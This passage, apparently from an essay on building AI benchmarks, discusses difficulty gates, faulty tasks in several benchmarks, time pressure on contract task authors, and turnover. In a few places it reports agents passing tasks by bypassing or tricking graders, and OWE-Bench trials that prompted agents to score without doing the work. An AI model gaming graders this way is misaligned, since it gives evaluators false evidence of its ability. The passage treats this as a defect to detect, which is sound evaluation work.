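| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement by at least one expert | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects | Any revision, including to the rationale | 46% |
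| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects | Validity unsettled | 28% |
| Estimate from the scores in Zhai and colleagues | All subjects, text-only | Revised wording or answer | About 26% |

The scores also suggest that many of the faulty questions were accepted because their faults made models fail them. The seven models answered 8% to 20% of these questions correctly before the revisions and 43% to 52% afterward. The repaired questions were not unusually hard, since every model scored higher on them than on the revised benchmark as a whole. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, scored 52% on the repaired questions and 43% overall.

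One of them concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked what share of the draft the second model should accept if both are the same model. In theory it should accept everything, but the answer key gave a lower share because tiny hardware differences can change a model's calculations. A model that gave the textbook answer would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question get accepted.

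The improvement deserves limited weight for two reasons. Experts made the final decisions, but AI models suggested some of the revisions, so the new answers may lean toward what models tend to say. The overall scores also include the 689 unsettled questions, and any wrong answers among those make the rest of the benchmark look harder than it is.

None of these audits shows how much of the problem came from the prizes, the gate or the five-minute rule, because all three applied to every question. The prizes may well have attracted careless or overly clever questions. But even without prize money, this gate and a light review could have produced similar results if honest authors had made errors in a few percent of their questions.

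### Agent tasks that no model has passed

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about agent benchmarks. It studies the records of 1,081 submissions to Terminal-Bench 3, including 28,801 runs. For 125 of the 639 tasks with scores, no ordinary attempt by an agent had earned credit.

For each of the 125, the researchers checked whether the reference solution worked, whether technical breakdowns had caused at least half of the failures, and whether agents could pass by bypassing the grader. They assigned the task to the first problem they found:

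| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution fails | 14 |
| Technical breakdowns caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Agents can pass only by bypassing the grader | 4 |
| Too little evidence that the task is solvable | 21 |
| No problem found | 78 |

At least 26 of the tasks (21%) therefore had a known problem, and another 21 might have had one. The records also cover submissions that the maintainers rejected, so these figures are not defect rates for the released benchmark.

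A leaderboard score of 0% does not show why agents failed, as two of the 125 tasks illustrate. Agents failed iron-codex in all 33 attempts, typically after writing about 275,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but its reference solution works. On pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 attempts ended in a technical breakdown before the agent had done any substantial work.

A gate based on pass rates would admit many ambiguous or broken tasks. Agents passed an average of only 17% of attempts at submissions that reviewers rejected as ambiguous and 18% at those rejected for broken or unpredictable setups, compared with 64% at those rejected as too easy. The average was 41% for tasks with graders that agents could trick, so a gate would probably remove only some of these. The categories are approximate because an AI model read the reviewers' comments and assigned one main reason to each rejection.

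### Making the gate safer

The easiest safeguard is to run the reference solution before admitting a task. In the Terminal-Bench 3 records, this exposed problems in 14 of the 125 tasks. However, one successful run is fairly weak evidence, because a test that fails at random may happen to pass that time. Of the 78 tasks in which Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found no problem, 53 had only one recorded run of the reference solution.

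Running the reference solution also removes only strictly unsolvable tasks. It leaves many other broken ones, such as the pylint task in SWE-bench Verified, and accepting only tasks that models fail favors those too.

Developers can get stronger evidence by requiring an agent to succeed at least once across many attempts. A success proves that an agent can earn credit with only what the task provides, as long as someone reads the successful attempt to check that the agent didn't cheat. But the requirement also removes sound tasks that are very hard. If agents succeed on a task 2% of the time, eight attempts have only a 15% chance of including a success, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 150 attempts. A task that is beyond all current models will be rejected no matter how many attempts are made.

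*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to building tasks, recommends running agents in batches of five and finding out what their failures have in common. If the task author expected one step to be hard but every agent fails at another, the author has to change the instruction, the environment or the explanation of why the task is hard. For example, if a task is supposed to test whether an agent can diagnose a slow database, and every agent makes the diagnosis but saves its report in the wrong folder, the agents probably failed because the instruction was unclear.

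This kind of investigation can find faults that are hard to see in a task's files. When repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues first had an AI agent compare each task's instruction with its tests and reference solution, and a person reviewed the results. This flagged 161 tasks. They then ran four agent setups on every task and had an AI model judge whether the agent or the task caused each failure. This second check flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first check had not flagged.

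Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose giving agents a series of hints, but have not run the experiment. If a small hint turns failure into success, the instruction may have left out something the agent needed. If agents succeed only after a lot of help, the task itself is more likely to be hard.

Removing defective tasks after the gate doesn't necessarily make a benchmark easy, but it can make it much smaller. Guo started with 5,735 photos that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong. Other classifiers identified 22% of these correctly. Guo then kept only the 444 photos that, according to both sets of human relabelers, showed the labeled object and nothing else in ImageNet's categories. The same classifiers identified only 44% of them. An agent benchmark that shrank this much would lose a lot of expensive work, so it is better to catch defects before anyone builds a full task.

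### OWE-Bench's gate

Mercor's OWE-Bench, released in November 2026, combines a difficulty gate with several of these safeguards. Its engineering tasks give agents 4 to 18 hours to improve something, such as a database program or an aircraft design. Each task has a baseline (the starting version's score) and a ceiling (an estimate of the best attainable result) rather than a pass mark. Cole and colleagues rejected a task in its current form if a leading agent's average score over three attempts was at least two-thirds of the way from the baseline to the ceiling.

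Before building a task, authors had to submit a proposal that included how the grader would check the work, and the proposal had to pass a review. Automated checks then confirmed that an invalid submission received the lowest score and that the unchanged starting version received the baseline score. The team also told agents to get a high score without doing the work, and in some of these trials gave them the grader's code. Finally, three human reviewers had to approve each task.

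About 400 tasks passed the automated checks, and Mercor accepted the best 26. The difficulty gate was only one reason for rejection, so these figures don't show how many tasks it removed. Such a project could still be risky for authors. If Mercor paid only for accepted tasks, an author whose task passed the automated checks would have had only about a 1 in 15 chance of being paid for it.

Cole and colleagues acknowledge that OWE-Bench scores are low partly because of the gate, and that the scores don't represent performance on typical engineering work. A gate can also be unfair to the models used to apply it, because developers remove tasks that those models do well on. To reduce this bias, Cole and colleagues used four models from two companies. The four included second-placed GPT-6 Astra but not the top-ranked model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so the gate could account for some of the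 10-point gap between them.

Continuous scores make it less likely that a task will be completely unsolvable. Claude Fable 5.2 beat the baseline on all 26 tasks in at least one of its eight attempts, so an agent can earn some credit on every one. But a ceiling that is too high causes a milder form of the same problem, because the gate then favors tasks whose authors were too optimistic about what is possible. Suppose the best attainable result is only 80% of the way to the ceiling, and an agent gets 80% of the way to that result. The agent scores 64%, and the gate admits the task. With an accurate ceiling, the agent would score 80%, and the gate would reject the task.

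Cole and colleagues acknowledge that some of their ceilings may be out of reach. Only six are exact answers, such as solving every chess puzzle in a set. The others include engineering estimates, small improvements on the best known result, and two targets the authors simply chose. It can take many attempts to find out whether a ceiling is realistic. On the aircraft task, 14 models made 112 attempts, and only one reached the ceiling.

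## Time pressure

A task author may not have the hours it takes to find out whether a ceiling is realistic or whether agents fail the task for the right reason. *What Do We Know About Time Pressure in Software Development* (Kuutila, Mantyla and colleagues, 2020) defines time pressure as a shortage of time relative to what the task demands. A deadline therefore creates time pressure only when it leaves less time than the work needs, such as a week for a ten-day job.

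Time pressure often accompanies piece rates, but each can occur without the other. An author who earns a fee per task can always spend another hour checking it but bears the cost, which was about $4 an hour in the worked example with the $600 fee. An author on an hourly wage loses nothing by checking, but can't do it if the project allows five hours per task and the author has already used them. Hourly pay doesn't solve that problem, and a longer deadline doesn't remove a piece-rate author's reason to hurry.

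Hourly pay becomes similar to a piece rate when a company pays only up to a target time. At $50 an hour with a five-hour target, an author who spends eight hours on a task earns $250, or about $31 an hour. An author who finishes in four hours earns $200, whereas a fixed rate of $250 per task would reward the faster work.

### The steps that go first

Suppose a benchmark task takes eight hours to create well. Its author spends five hours writing the instruction, environment, reference solution and grader, half an hour running the solution in a fresh container, an hour and a half trying other solutions against the grader, and an hour looking for unstated assumptions in the instruction. If the limit is seven and a half hours, the author can probably work a little faster without harm. A five-hour limit leaves enough time to write all four parts but none to check them, and a reviewer who sees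 only the submission may not notice that the checks were skipped.

Task authors who are short of time are likely to cut checks first, because checking comes at the end, when the task already seems to work. Research on programmers suggests a similar pattern. DX's *Time Pressure in Software Development*, a summary of a research review, says that studies reported effects of time pressure most often in the quality assurance stage of a project. The reviewers thought this might be partly because testing traditionally comes at the end.

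| Skipped step | What goes unnoticed | Likely defect |
|---|---|---|
| Running the reference solution in a clean environment | A program, file or setting that exists only on the author's machine | Unsolvable or otherwise broken task |
| Trying a different correct solution | Tests that accept only the author's approach | Broken task |
| Trying a wrong or empty solution | Tests that check too little | Leaky task |
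| Looking for unstated assumptions | A requirement that only the author knows about | Broken task |

These steps take very different amounts of time. A clean run takes mostly machine time, so even a hurried author may do it. Writing a second correct solution can take almost as long as writing the first. Testing an empty solution takes almost no time, and it would have exposed the fault that let do-nothing agents pass tasks on τ-bench.

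Published benchmarks contain all these defects, but nobody recorded whether the task authors were short of time. Task authors with enough time can also forget to check whether an empty solution passes.

### A survey of data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) has the most detailed figures on time limits. For the report, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Sixty-nine percent of respondents had an average estimated time for each task. More than half of that group, or over a third of all respondents, felt that the estimates were often too short for accurate work.

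Poor training can add to time pressure, since someone who has to learn the rules during a task needs longer to finish it. In the survey, 46% of respondents said they received tasks for which they lacked adequate training several times a week or more, and another 37% said this happened at least once a month. The survey also reports that 87% "regularly" received such tasks, but that word is too strong because the figure seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never".

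Workers said in interviews that they could lose pay if they exceeded a time limit. A search rater at the contractor Telus sometimes had five minutes to check a video that could be three hours long, and expected to be paid for only five minutes if the check took ten. A former worker on Outlier, another platform, described tasks that expired after an hour and then paid nothing. One project gave workers two hours to make an AI model misbehave and paid them nothing if they couldn't. That combines a time limit with something like a difficulty gate, and it gives workers a strong reason to accept the model's first apparent failure without checking whether their own instructions caused it.

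Some of this pressure doesn't affect the data, because a skipped task produces no bad label. More than 60% of workers at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them to someone else because they had too little time, and a third did so every week. A benchmark author could similarly abandon an idea that proves hard to verify, as long as the project's quota allows it.

The survey is better evidence about rating than about writing benchmarks. Typical respondents rated search results or chatbot answers, often in minutes, and their median wage was $15 an hour, compared with a median of $50 in current job listings. The two organizations recruited them through social media and worker networks after testing the questionnaire on union members. People with complaints were probably more likely to respond, so the percentages are poor estimates for the whole industry.

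### Activity monitoring and unpaid hours

*You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature in The Verge, describes work for Mercor that is much closer to writing agent tasks. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers, most of them under pseudonyms. Many wrote prompts and rubrics, and some had to find prompts that a model would fail. Others acted out the work of a consulting or banking team to produce documents for a simulated company, as the experts behind APEX-Agents did. One worker recalled several 16-hour days of this. However, these projects supplied data to clients, and Mercor may have set different deadlines for APEX-Agents, its own benchmark.

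Nearly all the workers said that as projects went on, requirements grew while pay and the time allowed fell. A retail expert's time target per task dropped from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. A writer who had enjoyed composing rubrics later also had to make the model fail, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less.

Dzieza traces this to how AI companies buy data. The buyer tries a first batch and then asks for something slightly different. If the new tasks take longer, the original price no longer covers them, so the vendor cuts pay or asks people to work faster. A company that commissions a benchmark could create the same pressure by adding requirements after agreeing on a price.

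Mercor tracked working time with Insightful, a program that recorded activity on the contractor's computer. The company could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive, and if the contractor typed nothing for a few minutes, the program asked whether they had been working. This kind of tracking is poorly suited to checking a benchmark task, because much of that work is reading, thinking and waiting for tests to finish.

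One worker, a television producer, switched off the time tracker Insightful while he read instructions. When he passed the target time, he switched it off again and kept working unpaid. He had seen colleagues admit in the group chat that they had gone over the target time on a hard task, then disappear from the project the next day.

Unpaid work of this kind may protect quality, because the task still gets the hours it needs. But it hides the problem from managers, who see people meeting the target and have no reason to raise it. It also makes the company's time records unreliable. If a task took eight hours and the records show three and a half, anyone who compares recorded hours with defects will underestimate the harm short deadlines do.

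Other workers used AI to save time. The retail expert asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a prompt that they couldn't answer, and then had another chatbot make the result sound more human. In an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, a rater at GlobalLogic, which evaluates Google's models, recalled being told to ask Gemini about unfamiliar subjects instead of spending an hour on research. If a benchmark author does this and the chatbot is wrong, its mistake can end up in the rubric. The grader will then reject correct answers and reward any model that makes the same mistake.

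Mercor disputes part of this description. Its spokesperson Heidi Hagberg told Dzieza that the company offers project-based contract work that can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected something more like a full-time job. This addresses cancelled projects better than shrinking time targets. According to Futurism, a spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the monitoring software is there to stop contractors from cutting corners, and that the company had caught some of them using AI to rate AI output. The retail expert's account supports the company's worry about AI use, but she turned to chatbots after her time limit had fallen by more than half, and she switched off the monitoring software before using them.

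### Austin's model of shortcuts

*The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (Austin, 2001) uses a mathematical model to study programmers who care about quality but fear that missing a deadline will damage their careers. A programmer who runs out of time can either admit it or take a shortcut that nobody will notice for a while. Managers often try to prevent shortcuts by setting the deadline later than their best estimate, but Austin showed that this doesn't always protect quality. The model implies that tighter deadlines can even reduce shortcuts, which INFORMS (2001) reported under the headline *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study*.

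A very tight deadline could lead to fewer shortcuts than a generous one. Suppose that 100 authors each write one benchmark task and that taking a shortcut carries a 10% risk of being caught and dismissed. With a generous deadline, only five authors run out of time. Because they stand out, asking for an extension carries a 30% risk of dismissal, so all five take the shortcut. With a very tight deadline, 80 authors run out of time. The manager can't dismiss them all and concludes that the deadline was unrealistic, so the risk of dismissal for asking falls to 2%. All 80 ask for an extension, and nobody takes a shortcut.

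The argument holds only if being late becomes safer when many people are late. That may not be true of large contractor projects, because vendors keep a surplus of vetted workers and can easily replace slow ones. If the risk of asking for an extension stayed at 30% under the tight deadline, all 80 late authors would take the shortcut. The producer described colleagues who vanished after admitting they were late, which suggests that his project was closer to this case.

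The model also suggests a remedy other than more time. A project can make it safe to submit a task late, or with a note listing the missing checks so that reviewers know where to look.

### When pressure does no harm

Studies of real teams disagree on whether time pressure lowers quality. Lohan, Acton and Conboy (2014), in *Decision-Making Quality in Software Development*, describe the results as often paradoxical. In the widely accepted "inverted-U" account, teams do better as pressure rises to a certain point, then worse as it rises further. Lohan and colleagues also cite Austin's paper as suggesting that teams perform better under pressure, but Austin derives that conclusion from a model, so it isn't an independent observation.

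Time pressure may have a threshold effect, since limiting the eight-hour task to seven and a half hours uses up slack, whereas limiting it to five removes the checks. Pressure can also coincide with better work. *Impact of time pressure on software quality* notes that quality has risen with time pressure where incentives depended on the pace of work. But "performance" in this literature can mean different things. One case study discussed in *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) relates pressure to development effort, and a team can look efficient on that measure because it tested less.

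DX reports that time pressure either improves experts' performance or harms it less than it harms novices'. This is mildly reassuring about benchmarks such as APEX-Agents, whose contributors were experienced professionals. But an experienced lawyer may never have written a rubric for an AI grader, and would be a novice at that part of the work.

James reports that tight deadlines encourage labelers to make superficial judgments and discourage them from exploring when they are unsure. This can raise agreement between labelers without making their labels more accurate, because people in a hurry tend to pick the same obvious answer. Likewise, two hurried reviewers who both approve a task may have made the same quick check. James also found evidence that long sessions without breaks cause fatigue and make responses less consistent, so a longer working day is a poor substitute for a later deadline.

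### Time and accuracy in *Bias in the Loop*

A large labeling experiment shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of time. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people on the research platform Prolific to check greenhouse gas emissions figures. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure that had supposedly come from an AI system, and decided whether the figure was right. The researchers had planted the errors, so they knew the correct answers. They measured accuracy on the last seven tables.

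The total time people spent had almost no correlation with their accuracy (below 0.04), and the average time per table was 55 seconds for both right and wrong answers. But when Beck and colleagues accounted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and the experimental conditions, people who took more time were more accurate. These people missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures.

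Both results can be true. A few people who left the page open during lunch could easily hide a relationship in a simple correlation, but they would have had little influence on the second analysis, which sorted people into four groups by time. Slower and faster participants may also have differed in other ways that affected accuracy.

Neither result shows the effect of controlling how long people work, because participants chose their own pace. Careful people may take longer, in which case making a careless person spend another minute might not improve their work. A strict limit might also worsen the work of people who had been using their time well.

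The type of error mattered far more than anything the researchers varied. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Beck and colleagues suggest that difficulty, rather than motivation, may have limited performance, which would explain why a bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference. Similarly, a longer deadline may not help much if a task author has misunderstood the grader.

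The experiment also tested the effect of extra work by requiring some participants to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while others only had to mark it. Those with the extra step marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more errors. Their overall accuracy was no lower, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Task authors and reviewers face much more extra work than this, since reporting a fault in a grader may mean rewriting it. Near a deadline, they have good reason to decide that a doubtful test is fine.

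### From labels and programs to agent tasks

Results from the labeling experiments probably apply best to small, repeated decisions, such as whether an instruction matches a rubric. They provide little evidence about building a task, because a task author works for hours and can choose which parts of the job to drop, while a labeler who judges a table in under a minute either sees the error or doesn't. The labeling experiments also had known answers. For a new agent task, the author often supplies the only answer, so an error can go unnoticed unless someone else solves the task.

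Programming is a closer match, since a coding task's environment and grader are software. But programmers usually get more feedback than task authors. Tests can reveal mistakes in their code, and users complain about the ones the tests miss, whereas a faulty grader often goes unreported. Programmers who stay with a product also have to deal with their own shortcuts later, which a contractor on a project of a few weeks usually doesn't. Time pressure might therefore do more harm to agent tasks than to ordinary software, although an author with only one task to write and a generous reviewer could well be an exception.

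The size of the effect is uncertain. Humanity's Last Exam had one of the few documented time limits on benchmark work, but its five-minute rule applied to reviewers rather than authors. It also offered prizes and required questions to meet a difficulty threshold, so the effect of the time limit is hard to isolate.

Vendors could learn more about the effects of time pressure from tasks they already have. When a project's time target falls from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, the same people have written similar tasks under three different limits. Independent solvers could attempt a random sample from each period without knowing which period a task came from. If the defect rate jumped after the second cut but not the first, that would suggest a threshold. The vendor would have to account for changes in the requirements, which often accompany a new target, and for authors who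 kept working after they stopped recording their time.

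## Turnover, outsourcing and lost knowledge

A comparison across time limits works only if the same authors stay on the project throughout, and on contract projects many don't. "Turnover" is used loosely for three separate problems: task authors leave, work passes from one firm to another, and nobody is responsible for a task after release.

Turnover, outsourcing and lost knowledge can each happen without the others. An outside firm may keep the same team for years, and an AI company may constantly replace its own staff. Task authors who stay with their employer may still have moved to another benchmark by the time a user reports a fault.

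### Three ways to lose knowledge

When task authors leave, the main risk is inconsistency. Written guidelines never cover every case, so a team fills the gaps in chat messages and reviewers' comments. Suppose the guidelines require each task's instructions to state everything its tests check. The first authors ask whether this includes the name of the output file, and a manager says it does. Six weeks later, most of those authors have left. Their replacements read the same guideline, assume an agent can work out the name from the code, and omit it. Both readings are reasonable, but the tests for the newer tasks will fail agents that choose a different name.

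When work passes between firms, assumptions can be lost. For example, a banker might write a task about valuing a company and give $412 million as the answer. The banker knows that an answer of about $430 million is also acceptable, because some analysts treat each year's cash as arriving in the middle of the year instead of at the end. An engineer at another firm, given only the first figure, writes a grader that accepts anything within 1% of it and so rejects the second. If the two shared an office, the engineer could prevent this error by asking the banker one question, but between firms that question may have to go through a project manager on each side. In the IBM study, the outside writers could reach the researchers only through a representative of their company.

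Tasks need maintenance after release, because a website may change and break a task, or a user may find a fault that was there from the start. Someone then has to read the bug report, work out what the grader was meant to do, repair it and run the task again. If the author's contract has ended and the benchmark's owner never gave anyone else the job, the fault stays in the benchmark.

### Cancelled projects in contract AI work

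Musen was a Mercor project that produced data for Meta. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* (2025) reports that more than 5,000 people worked on it at its peak. Some compared the output of different models, and *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts at AI startup Mercor* (Ngo, 2025) reports that workers also analyzed videos for Instagram and Facebook. On November 11, 2025, Mercor told them that the project was ending because its scope had changed. Several had recently heard that it would run until the end of the year. Mercor then offered them work on another project, Nova, which paid $16 an hour instead of $21. One contractor who moved to Nova told Business Insider that the tasks were the same.

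Mercor kept some of the workers' experience by inviting the same people back, but the loss of places to ask questions may have mattered more. Dzieza reports that Mercor removed workers from Musen's Slack. The Slack for Nova soon had only two channels, with no help room, no direct messages and no team leads. Workers didn't know whether they had to repeat assessments they had already done. They had presumably also lost access to any answers about doubtful cases in the old channels.

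A Mercor spokesperson told Business Insider that the information was "inaccurate" but wouldn't identify the errors, and said the company is open about the work being temporary. In its email to workers, Mercor presented the $16 rate as a way to provide steadier work, with a higher limit on weekly hours. Steadier work could help keep people on a project, but someone who had worked 20 hours a week on Musen would need to work just over 26 on Nova to earn the same.

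Some contractors change projects far more often. In *I Work in Hollywood. Everyone Who Used to Make TV Is Now Secretly Training AI*, television writer Ruth Fowler counts 20 contracts on five platforms in eight months (Fowler, 2026). Between February and April 2026, companies hired and dismissed her on seven projects across four platforms. Each time, she lost access to the task software, the chat channel and the shared documents without a message. Her first project was supposed to provide 20 hours a week for two months, but she got ten hours a week for two weeks. The project manager told the team he hadn't known it would end either. Mercor told Fowler that it tries to give "as much notice as possible when these projects change", and other companies gave similar replies.

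An instant lockout can leave problems in a benchmark, because authors often think of a problem after they have submitted a task and may have no way to report it once they lose access.

The interruptions often start with the AI company buying the data. Dzieza reports that after a first batch, the company may pause the work to see how the data affects its model, then switch vendors or decide it has enough. If it now wants only organic chemists, the other chemists have to leave. Mercor paused the first project of one contractor, Katya, after she had worked on it for two days, and cancelled it a few days later. A senior employee at a large data company told Dzieza that vendors rarely get much warning themselves.

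Secrecy makes it harder to reach a task's author later. Contractors usually know the buyer only as "the client", and if they learn its name, their contracts forbid them to tell anyone, including colleagues. The owner of a benchmark built this way might have to rely on the vendor to find whoever wrote a faulty task.

None of these accounts includes a turnover rate, and they focus on people with reason to complain, although Dzieza also mentions a linguist who had steady rubric work for a year. The accounts also don't cover published benchmarks, where work may be interrupted less often. A company that buys training data has to pause to see whether the data helped, while a benchmark's owner can often let authors continue until there are enough tasks.

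### Departures and arrivals in software teams

Studies of software teams can compare turnover with actual defects, because records show who changed which code. Mockus (2010) examined a large project at Avaya, which makes telephone systems, and estimated the probability that customers would report a defect in a given part of the code. According to a review by Aranda (2011), *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*, recent departures were associated with more defects, but arrivals had no apparent effect. Mockus's measures of organizational change explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was, although technical complexity mattered more.

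A likely reason is that developers who leave take with them the knowledge of why they made particular decisions. *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (Rigby, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) makes this argument and cites earlier research in which people who took over abandoned code made more mistakes.

Other teams have failed to reproduce Mockus's result. *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* (Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby, 2015) applied his method to Google's Chrome browser and found that both departures and arrivals were associated with fewer defects, after adjusting for the number of people who worked on each part of the code. Larger groups naturally have more departures and arrivals.

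*Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Palyart and colleagues, 2015) studied five open-source projects. It divided each project into modules and counted the lines that newcomers, leavers and continuing developers had changed over six-month periods. It then compared these counts with the number of later bug fixes relative to module size.

| Study | Software | Departures | Arrivals |
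|---|---|---|---|
| Mockus, as reviewed by Aranda | Avaya telephone software | More customer-reported defects | No apparent effect |
| Donadelli and colleagues | Google Chrome | Fewer defects after release | Fewer defects after release |
| Foucault and colleagues | Five open-source projects | No clear relationship | More bug fixes, clearly so in three projects |

The open-source result is weaker evidence against newcomers than it looks, because in four of the five projects, modules where continuing developers had been more active also had more bug fixes. Busy modules may attract more developers of both kinds and need more fixes. Foucault and colleagues tried to separate the newcomers' influence from factors such as module size, but their statistical models were too poor to use.

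Differences between the workplaces probably explain some of the disagreement. During Mockus's study, Avaya was laying people off and trying outsourcing, so departing developers may have had little time to explain their work. Chrome's team was growing rapidly, which made it more likely that someone who knew the code would remain. In open source, many people contribute a little and leave, and losing them does almost no harm.

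Newcomers' work also differed between the studies. Aranda suggests that newcomers at Avaya may have started with simple jobs. In Ansible, one of the open-source projects, some of the most active newcomers wrote a plugin for their employer's cloud storage service. The studies measured quality differently as well, one by bug-fixing changes to open-source modules and the other by complaints from telephone companies. A module may have few fixes because nobody has looked for its bugs.

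Departures from contract AI projects resemble those at Avaya more than those at Chrome, since hundreds of people can lose access on the same day. But benchmark tasks depend on each other much less than the parts of a program do, so an author who finishes a task and leaves doesn't usually make the next author's task worse. The exceptions involve things that many tasks share, such as guidelines, grading software or the simulated companies in APEX-Agents. Departures may therefore do less harm than the Avaya result suggests while people are writing tasks, but more when someone has to repair a task that only its author understood.

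### Organization and distance in Windows Vista

Two studies of Microsoft's Windows Vista help separate the effect of responsibility from the effect of distance. *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) examined Vista's 3,404 binaries, which are its program files and libraries, and calculated eight measures of the organization behind each one. One measure was the number of engineers who had worked on the binary and then left the company. Another was how far down the hierarchy responsibility for the binary lay, defined as the level at which one person's staff had made more than 75% of the edits.

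They used two-thirds of the binaries to build a statistical model and the rest to test it. The model had to predict which binaries would be especially prone to failures in the first six months after release.

| Information used for the prediction | Flagged binaries that were failure-prone | Failure-prone binaries that the model found |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational measures | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount and frequency of code changes | 78.6% | 79.9% |
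| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Test coverage | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

This is good evidence that organization and failures are correlated, but it doesn't isolate the effect of turnover. The model combined all eight measures, so its accuracy doesn't show how much departures contributed. One of the eight, the number of edits, isn't really a measure of organization and was also used in the model based on code changes. Difficult code could also cause both failures and departures, if engineers prefer to leave teams that are struggling with it.

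Microsoft's engineers were also usually new to the Windows Vista code they worked on. On average, 31 engineers worked on each binary that Vista inherited from an earlier Windows version, and only two of them had contributed to the same binary in Windows Server 2003. About 15 others had worked on earlier versions of Windows, so many of the people new to a binary still knew the wider system. A contractor who joins a benchmark project from another platform may not have that advantage.

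In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (2009), Bird, Devanbu and colleagues used Windows Vista to test whether distance between developers causes failures. They counted a binary as distributed if at least a quarter of the changes to it came from outside its main location. They repeated the analysis with several definitions of a location, from a building to a continent.

With one of these definitions, distributed binaries had 9.2% more failures on average. Most of that difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for the number of developers, because more people tended to work on distributed binaries. In a more detailed comparison with teams in a single building, the largest clear effect was 6% more failures.

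Microsoft had done a lot to reduce the problems of distance. Every site used the same tools and offered equivalent pay. Experienced employees moved from the headquarters in Redmond to Hyderabad early in the project and acted as go-betweens. Each piece of code had one developer in charge of it from design to maintenance. Bird and colleagues didn't test which of these practices helped, but they concluded that organizational divisions were a much stronger sign of trouble than geographical ones.

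Vista had no outsourced parts, and Bird and colleagues warn against expecting the same result from an outsourced project. Vista's development sites had worked together for years, and none had to fear closure if another performed better. Firms that compete for a benchmark contract have less reason to help each other, and their contractors may lose access to the project as soon as they deliver their work.

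### Outsourced and in-house work

Direct comparisons of defect rates in outsourced and in-house work are hard to interpret because companies don't choose at random what to outsource. They may send out the simplest work, which makes vendors look good, or the work that their own staff don't know how to do, which makes vendors look bad.

Evidence on dispersed projects is easier to find. Bird and colleagues describe research by Ramasubbu and Balan, who followed 42 projects over two years and found lower productivity and quality in the more dispersed ones. Quality management greatly reduced both effects. In another case, several Motorola sites built a trial version of a mobile phone network with a defect density below the industry average. The most important measures were appointing liaisons and making each site responsible for whole components throughout their life.

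Unlike the previous two cases, the IBM study of chatbot conversations compared outsourced with in-house work. Its reviewers accepted a smaller share of the outside company's work, but the two groups also differed in pay, experience and access to the researchers. Some of these differences often come with outsourcing, so a benchmark owner may care more about the total effect than its separate causes. But an owner who wants to reduce the effect needs to know the causes, because giving outside workers direct access to the researchers costs far less than hiring a new in-house team.

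The Motorola approach would be easy to apply to benchmarks. The banker and the engineer in the valuation example could stay jointly responsible for the task until other people had solved it. The engineer could then ask about the second valuation method, and the banker could see that the grader rejected it.

### OSWorld and the work after release

A task can also break while its author is still available and nobody else has taken over the work. OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark that tests whether agents can use ordinary desktop software, includes browser tasks on live websites. Some of its graders look for a particular element or address on a page. If the page is redesigned, an agent may still do the job correctly, but the grader records a failure because what it looks for no longer exists. In one task, the grader tried to read a travel date from an element that the website had removed.

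Zhu and colleagues, who created the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, found that such changes had caused OSWorld to understate an agent's success rate on browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

Stored copies of the websites, like those in WebArena, would have reduced the risk, but a copy takes work to build and gradually stops resembling the real site. Without copies, the number of broken tasks depends on how often someone checks. If 2% of the working tasks break each month and nobody repairs them, about 22% will have broken after a year and 38% after two. If someone repairs all the broken tasks every three months, the share never rises above about 6%.

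In July 2025, OSWorld's maintainers released OSWorld-Verified, a repaired edition, after working through about 300 reported problems, including outdated web tasks. The repairs made the benchmark much more useful, but scores from before and after them aren't directly comparable. Tasks that still depend on live sites can break again, and Terminal-Bench tasks that rely on outside software or data can break too.

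Both benchmarks had people willing to collect reports and publish a new version. Many academic benchmarks probably don't, because students graduate and publishing a new paper usually earns more credit than repairing an old benchmark. Commercial owners have more money for maintenance, but they may prefer to spend it on a harder replacement once models do well on the current version.

Someone other than the author can repair a task. Contracted engineers did much of the repair work on SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks came from other people's software projects. They had the code, the official fix and its tests. But for a task in law or finance, the author's rubric may be the only record of why an answer is right. A short note could preserve much of what a successor needs, including which other answers are acceptable, which outside sources the task depends on and when the author last checked them. The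 note might take ten minutes to write, but an author paid per task isn't paid for that time unless the benchmark's owner requires the note for acceptance.

### Fresh authors and a stable core

Some turnover may improve a benchmark. Foucault and colleagues summarize theories that a team's knowledge becomes narrow and outdated if nobody new joins, and that a team can do better when its most dissatisfied members leave. An author who has written fifty tasks may reuse the same few tricks. A model trained on similar tasks by the same person could learn those tricks without getting better at the work being tested.

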